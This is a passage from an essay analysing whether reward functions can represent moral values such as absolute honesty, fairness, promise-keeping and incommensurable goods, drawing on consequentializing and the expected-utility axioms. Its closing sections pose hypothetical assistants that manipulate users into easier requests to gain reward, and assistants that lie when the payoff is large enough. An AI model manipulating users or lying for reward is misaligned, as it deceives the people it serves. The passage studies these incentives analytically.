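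An impossibility theorem doesn't show that training must fail. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedoms. A designer who thinks that neither option is better could reward a language model for saying so. The designer's ranking of the model's answers is complete, so an ordinary reward can represent it, but the model may learn a value that leaves the two countries unranked. The axioms restrict the designer's preferences about the model's behaviour, not the ideas the model can learn to use. Only experiments could show whether a model trained this way would act on such a value as well as talk about it.

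### Which values strain which conditions

We can learn more from the theorems about representing values than about instilling them. The table shows which conditions are hard to reconcile with some familiar moral ideas when a reward has to rank all behaviour.

| Value | Condition it strains | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Never lying, whatever the gain | Continuity | Strict for the full ranking, but a large penalty can get the best behaviour right |
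| The best *expected* result for the worst off | Independence, so no weighted sum works | Strict |
| The best *actual* result for the worst off | Temporal γ-indifference | Memory repairs it |
| Keeping promises, and giving people what they deserve | Temporal γ-indifference | Memory repairs it |
| Leaving other people's options open | The definition of a goal, which leaves out the environment | Strict across environments, but absent in a known one |
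| Declining to rank incommensurable goods | Completeness | Approximate: the reward adds comparisons nobody made |

An absolute rule against lying is what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a *side-constraint*. It limits what an agent may do in pursuing its goals, and no goal can outweigh it. A lie is easier to handle than the drone operator's tiny differences in risk, because the agent either chooses to lie or doesn't.

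Suppose an assistant's other rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, with γ = 0.9, so their discounted sum is at most 10. If each lie subtracts 11, an assistant that lies has an expected return below 0 from that step on, while one that stays honest gets at least 0. The best policy is never to lie, in any environment where an honest option is always available. From an absolutist's point of view, however, the ranking of other policies is still wrong. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a single lie lowers the expected return by only 0.011, so a slightly more helpful assistant that takes this chance ranks above an honest one.

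Gabriel thinks it may be hard to specify rights robustly and to guarantee that an optimizing agent respects them. He considers constrained optimization perhaps the most promising approach, but notes that designers have to specify the constraints fully in advance and that agents tend to respect them only approximately. These serious worries mostly concern writing the rule down and training the agent to follow it. The calculation above assumes there is already a way to tell which statements are lies.

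Concern for the worst off can mean two things, as in the example of the robot that delivers food to two villages. Memory helps only if the concern is for how much the villages *actually* receive.

Memory can also help with fairness. Suppose two patients need the same dose of medicine, and giving it to either one is equally good. By Independence, a coin flip between them is no better than picking one, yet many people think it is fairer. If the state records whether a fair draw took place, the reward can include a bonus for holding one. "Ann gets the dose after a draw" is then a different outcome from "Ann gets the dose", and preferring the draw no longer violates Independence. This works only if the draw is an event that the state can record. If the robot's policy just picks each patient half the time, then whenever Ann gets the dose, the trajectory looks the same as if the robot always picked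 Ann.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that Markov rewards can't easily express values such as promises and narrative coherence unless engineers choose the states carefully. To illustrate narrative coherence, many people would prefer a life whose three periods have a welfare of 1, 2 and 3 to one with 3, 2 and 1, although both add up to 6. If the state records the previous period's welfare, the reward can be the current welfare plus any change since that period. The improving life then gets a total reward of 1 + 3 + 4 = 8, and the declining one gets 3 + 1 + 0 = 4.

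For promises, the state has to record what the agent has promised, to whom, and whether that person has released the agent from the promise or extracted it by a threat. A reward of 1 for each kept promise would encourage the agent to keep making trivial promises, while a penalty for each broken one wouldn't. Giving people what they deserve similarly requires a record of what they have done. With this memory, a reward function can express these values, but someone still has to make the moral judgment about which parts of the past matter.

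Memory doesn't help a reward function capture whether a robot leaves people's options open, for the same reason it couldn't help with the vacuum whose flap might lock. If a care robot closes a patient's bedroom door every night and the patient never tries to leave, no record of the past shows whether the robot has locked the patient in.

When goods are incommensurable, the comparisons that a reward adds could do harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that a system might reliably steer people towards certain careers or forms of society before they have formed a preference. They also cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

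### Recasting any moral view as maximization

*Consequentialism* judges acts by how good their outcomes are. When a moral theory seems not to be about maximizing, philosophers can reply by *consequentializing* it, which means finding a version of consequentialism that gives the same verdicts. *Consequentializing moral theories* (Portmore, 2007) provides a recipe, which is to treat whatever the theory counts as relevant to whether an act is right as relevant to how good the outcome is. For instance, if breaking a promise is wrong under the theory, then an outcome that contains a broken promise is worse for that reason.

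Portmore argues that this works for any plausible theory. *Going Algorithmic* quotes James Dreier's similar thesis that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist equivalent, and that "the two views agree on the deontic status of every act", meaning whether it is required, permitted or forbidden.

A reward of 0 for whatever a moral theory permits and −1 for whatever it forbids is a small-scale version of consequentializing. Like Dreier's thesis, it guarantees the right verdicts but not the right ranking of wrong acts, since a small lie and a murder both get −1. Consequentializing in this sense therefore supports the claim that some reward makes the wanted behaviour optimal, but leaves open whether some reward ranks all behaviour correctly.

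*(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*, a forum post, reports an argument that such results favour consequentialism, because consequentialists can account for rights, duties and virtues, whereas theories based on these can't account for the importance of consequences. This asymmetry doesn't exist if we compare only the theories' verdicts about actions. Skalse and Abate's converse result implies that we can turn any reward maximizer into a rule follower by forbidding every action that isn't optimal, which is as easy as the reverse.

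### Limits on the recasting

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that not every moral theory can be consequentialized. He thinks consequentialism would be empty if it were compatible with every moral theory. He defines consequentialism precisely, starting from its commitment to "maximizing the good", and shows that several sorts of theory don't fit the definition.

One dispute is about whose good the agent maximizes. Many people think you shouldn't tell a lie even to prevent two other people from lying. But if everyone shares one ranking of outcomes, and a world with one lie is better than an otherwise similar world with two, then you should lie. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes the usual solution, which is to let value depend on the agent and the time, so that each agent gives infinite disvalue to their own lies. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's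 Point of View*, disagrees with Brown, Portmore and others about whether this is necessary, arguing that a ranking shared by everyone is logically consistent with constraints like the one against lying.

A reward function can easily express values that are relative to an agent, since it can penalize that agent's actions and ignore everyone else's. The problem returns if a company trains a fleet of assistants on a shared reward that penalizes every lie any of them tells. One assistant may then lie to stop two others from lying.

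Relativity to time is harder to represent. Suppose an assistant can either break one promise today or face a situation tomorrow in which it must break two. With a penalty of 10 for each broken promise and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the total discounted penalty is 10 for breaking one today and 18 for waiting, so the assistant breaks one today. Giving promises strict priority doesn't change this, because the assistant would still minimize the number it breaks. But someone who treats promises as a side-constraint thinks the assistant should keep today's promise. A discount factor below 1/2 would produce that choice. If waiting meant breaking three promises, though, the discount factor would have to be below 1/3, and such a short-sighted assistant would be of little use.

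The designer could instead excuse the assistant whenever every available action breaks a promise. Tomorrow's penalty would then be 0, and the assistant would keep today's promise. But it could also escape its obligations by deliberately making conflicting promises. Preventing this would require a state that records whether the conflict was the assistant's fault.

Some theories also hold that there are real moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. This is a problem for maximizers because, among finitely many options, one is always at least as good as the rest. *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* (2020) describes at least five ways to build a version of consequentialism that matches such theories. With rewards, a simple approach is to separate "optimal" from "permissible". If every action in a dilemma gets −1, the agent must still take one, but the negative reward marks it as wrong.

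### Redescribing outcomes and adding memory

Consequentializing resembles state augmentation, since both add detail to a description until a simple formula fits. Both also face the objection that their results are trivial. Every moral theory ranks outcomes if outcomes may include anything the theory counts as morally relevant, and every preference satisfying the four axioms about gambles has a Markov reward if the state may include the entire past. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the extreme case of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases explains the behaviour perfectly but predicts nothing else.

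The charge of emptiness is weaker against state augmentation because remembering more takes more states, and every extra state makes learning harder. The claim that a *small* record is enough for a certain value can be false, so it isn't empty. A philosopher who adds a broken promise to the description of an outcome doesn't face this difficulty, because nobody has to learn from the result.

The robot can record that someone asked for coffee, but it can't read "undeserved" or "unfair" from a sensor. If we put them in the state, whatever computes the state has to apply the moral theory, so most of the difficulty moves from the reward to that computation.

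The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three types of consequentializing, with different motives, and notes that many objections apply only to certain types. A philosopher who hopes to vindicate consequentialism has reason to worry if recasting other moral theories as consequentialist is empty. An engineer has yet another motive, which is to find a reward that works, and would accept an empty recasting if it didn't require knowing every verdict in advance.

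Agreement about verdicts may not be enough for an engineer either, because a trained system will meet new situations. Suppose one assistant has learned that a lie carries a penalty of 1,000 and another has learned never to lie. They behave identically while no lie can gain more than 500, but the first will lie once doing so gains 2,000.

### Whether the methods favour some values

Gabriel argues that reinforcement learning will probably be easier to align with theories that share its structure of maximizing reward over time under uncertainty. His main example is act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that creates the greatest happiness for the greatest number. He finds it less obvious how to use reinforcement learning for other theories, such as *satisficing*, which requires only that people have enough of certain goods.

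Part of satisficing, or settling for enough, is easy to express. If a robot should bring each resident three meals a day, the state can count meals and the reward can stop at three. But a robot trained on this reward still maximizes the *chance* that everyone gets three meals, and it might go to enormous lengths to raise that chance from 99% to 99.9%. Making 99% good enough requires a threshold on a probability, which violates Independence, so memory can't help. Gabriel mentions *quantilizers*, a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that may leave an agent indifferent between the outcomes in a top tier. Quantilizers change how the agent chooses rather than its reward.

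He also points out that Kantian and contractualist theories require an agent to understand what a reason is and to test reasons in hypothetical cases. In 2020, most artificial agents were far from able to do this. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues described language models as capable of rudimentary moral reasoning. Models have improved a great deal since, so this obstacle now looks smaller.

Gabriel concludes that the methods we use to build agents may influence which values we can encode, and suggests that designers may have to aim deliberately for openness to many values. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021) supports this view, arguing that the best way to meet certain moral demands may be to add technical elements unrelated to reward.

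Two recent papers make similar complaints about the field as a whole. The survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) finds that consequentialism and utilitarianism "have thrived under machine learning paradigms" and warns against marginalizing other schools of thought. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that alignment relies on economic ideas such as expected utility, and that current methods treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging.

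These complaints are partly about what researchers choose to do, which the theorems can't explain. A reward function can penalize lies heavily and ignore happiness altogether, so it doesn't have to be utilitarian. The mathematics favours a certain structure, in which every pair of options is ranked and every good can be traded off against the others. Utilitarianism has that structure, but so does a theory that judges an agent only by how many promises it breaks.

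Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem begins before anyone chooses a reward, because a preference ranks one option above another without including the reason. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and richer concepts such as honesty and health, so a system that learns only the preferences may generalize in ways people wouldn't endorse. They would use learned rewards only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against each other. For broader systems, they propose standards that suit the system's social role, such as what a good assistant would do, and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. Abel and Ho are more optimistic about preferences, speculating that any account of goals that relates to experience can ultimately be expressed as some kind of preference relation.

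Both could be right. A preference relation might record everything a good assistant would do without explaining why. The explanation would still matter for training, since it could affect how the system behaves in situations nobody has ranked.

### Whether anything worth wanting is lost

A defender of reward functions can argue that the axioms are requirements of rationality. If they are, the preferences that reward functions can't represent are irrational, and we lose nothing by leaving them out.

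According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Johan Gustafsson (2022) gives the most extensive argument of this kind. He uses *money pumps*, which are series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave someone worse off, like the swaps between two jobs that ended in a lower salary. Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rational preferences are complete, and then uses Completeness in his arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity.

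Elliott Thornley (2023) replies that an agent can avoid such losses by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Sami Petersen (2023) formalized this rule and showed that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. If the reply succeeds, Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also need a new starting premise.

The main question is whether a rational choice may depend on options that are no longer available. Gustafsson accepts a principle called *Decision-Tree Separability*, on which only the part of the decision that still lies ahead matters. Thornley's rule violates it, because the agent has to remember what it turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is a reason to doubt the principle itself. That seems reasonable, since a person who keeps a promise also lets the past affect their choice. A defender could answer that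 a promise, unlike a rejected offer, still binds the person who made it.

The defence that unrepresentable preferences are irrational covers only some of the failures. Few people would call it irrational to keep promises, to want a life that improves or to care whether a door is locked, and none of these preferences violates an axiom about gambles. Representing the first two requires memory, and representing the third requires information about the environment. The defence is strongest for preferences that violate the Independence axiom. Once the state records whether a fair draw took place, a person can value fairness without violating the axiom, and it is hard to identify anything else of value that would require violating it.

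Completeness is the hardest axiom to justify, because a designer may want an AI system to leave some options unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant whose reward depends on the user's current request and which maximizes its total reward across requests. If it can get at most 1 on easy requests and 0.6 on hard ones, it can gain 0.4 each time it persuades the user to replace a hard request with an easy one.

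Adding 0.4 to the reward for hard requests would remove this incentive, but only if the figures are exactly right. If the assistant can earn 0.61 on hard requests, it would gain 0.01 by steering the user towards them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant complete preferences for any fixed series of requests but none between different series. A small change in reward then wouldn't give it a reason to influence what the user asks for. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

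A designer who prefers an ordinary reward could penalize manipulation directly. The designer's own preference would then be complete, because it would rank an assistant that doesn't manipulate the user above one that does. But the penalty works only if something can recognize manipulation, including forms nobody thought of during training, whereas an assistant with the right gaps in its preferences would have no reason to manipulate the user.
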